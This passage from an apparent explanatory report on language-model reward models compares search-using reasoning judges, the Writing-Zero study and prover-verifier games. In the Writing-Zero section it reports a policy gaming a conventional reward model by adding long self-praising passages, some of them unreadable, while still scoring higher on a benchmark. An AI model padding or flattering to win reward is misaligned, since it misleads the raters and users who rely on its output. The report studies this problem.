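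| Reward model used to choose the pairs | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 39.0 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 45.9 |
| RM-R1, reasons without search | 41.0 | 48.8 | 51.5 | 47.1 |
| OpenReward, reasons and searches | 43.3 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 48.0 |

Accuracy rose by about two points with search and about one point without it. The gain was largest on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions and absent on TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions. The training prompts came from UltraFeedback, a general collection, and many of them may have involved little that the search tools could check. Searching also slows down every judgement and can't settle a question whose answer isn't in the sources.

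### Writing, where there is no right answer

A reasoning judge can also reduce the rewards for polished but empty writing. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used human preferences to train a reward model for creative writing. The model writes criteria for the task, critiques two texts and scores each from 0 to 10. During the policy's training, it compared each new text with one picked at random from the same group.

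A conventional reward model agreed with human preferences more often than the reasoning judge did on two sets of writing (64.7 and 62.8 per cent, against 57.5 and 54.8), perhaps because it had learned from far more data. But it was easier to exploit. The policy trained with it added long passages explaining how well the text met the request, averaging 417 in length, compared with 58 for the policy trained with the reasoning judge. Some of the first policy's output became unreadable, yet that policy scored higher on WritingBench, a public benchmark.

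Jia and colleagues changed both the reinforcement-learning algorithm and the reward model, so either could have caused the difference. In another pair of runs, which started from a model already trained on examples, people preferred the new method's text in 28 of 166 cases, the conventional method's in 18, and neither in 120. That lead could easily be chance. The study did not measure whether the texts were true, so it is evidence of less padding but not of more correctness.

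### Answers that people can check

Developers can also change the answers instead of the judge. Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier games made solutions easier for people to judge but somewhat less accurate.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how people use the answers. In a made-up example, one model is right 90 per cent of the time, and readers accept 60 per cent of its right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. A second, clearer model is right 80 per cent of the time, and readers accept 90 per cent of its right answers and 20 per cent of its wrong ones.

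| Out of 100 answers | More accurate model | Clearer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 80 |
| Right and accepted | 54 | 72 |
| Wrong and accepted | 5 | 4 |
| Judged correctly by readers | 59 | 88 |

The first model is better for someone who uses every answer unchecked, but someone who checks the answers and uses only those that seem right gets more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones from the second. Here presentation is useful in itself because it helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones, whereas merely persuasive writing would make them accept more of both.

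Clearer answers would also improve the feedback a reward model learns from. If the readers in this example were raters, 88 per cent of their verdicts on the second model's answers would be correct, compared with 59 per cent for the first.

However, the prover-verifier method can't start from those labels, because its reward depends on whether each solution is correct. Developers therefore need problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school mathematics, where such problems are plentiful.
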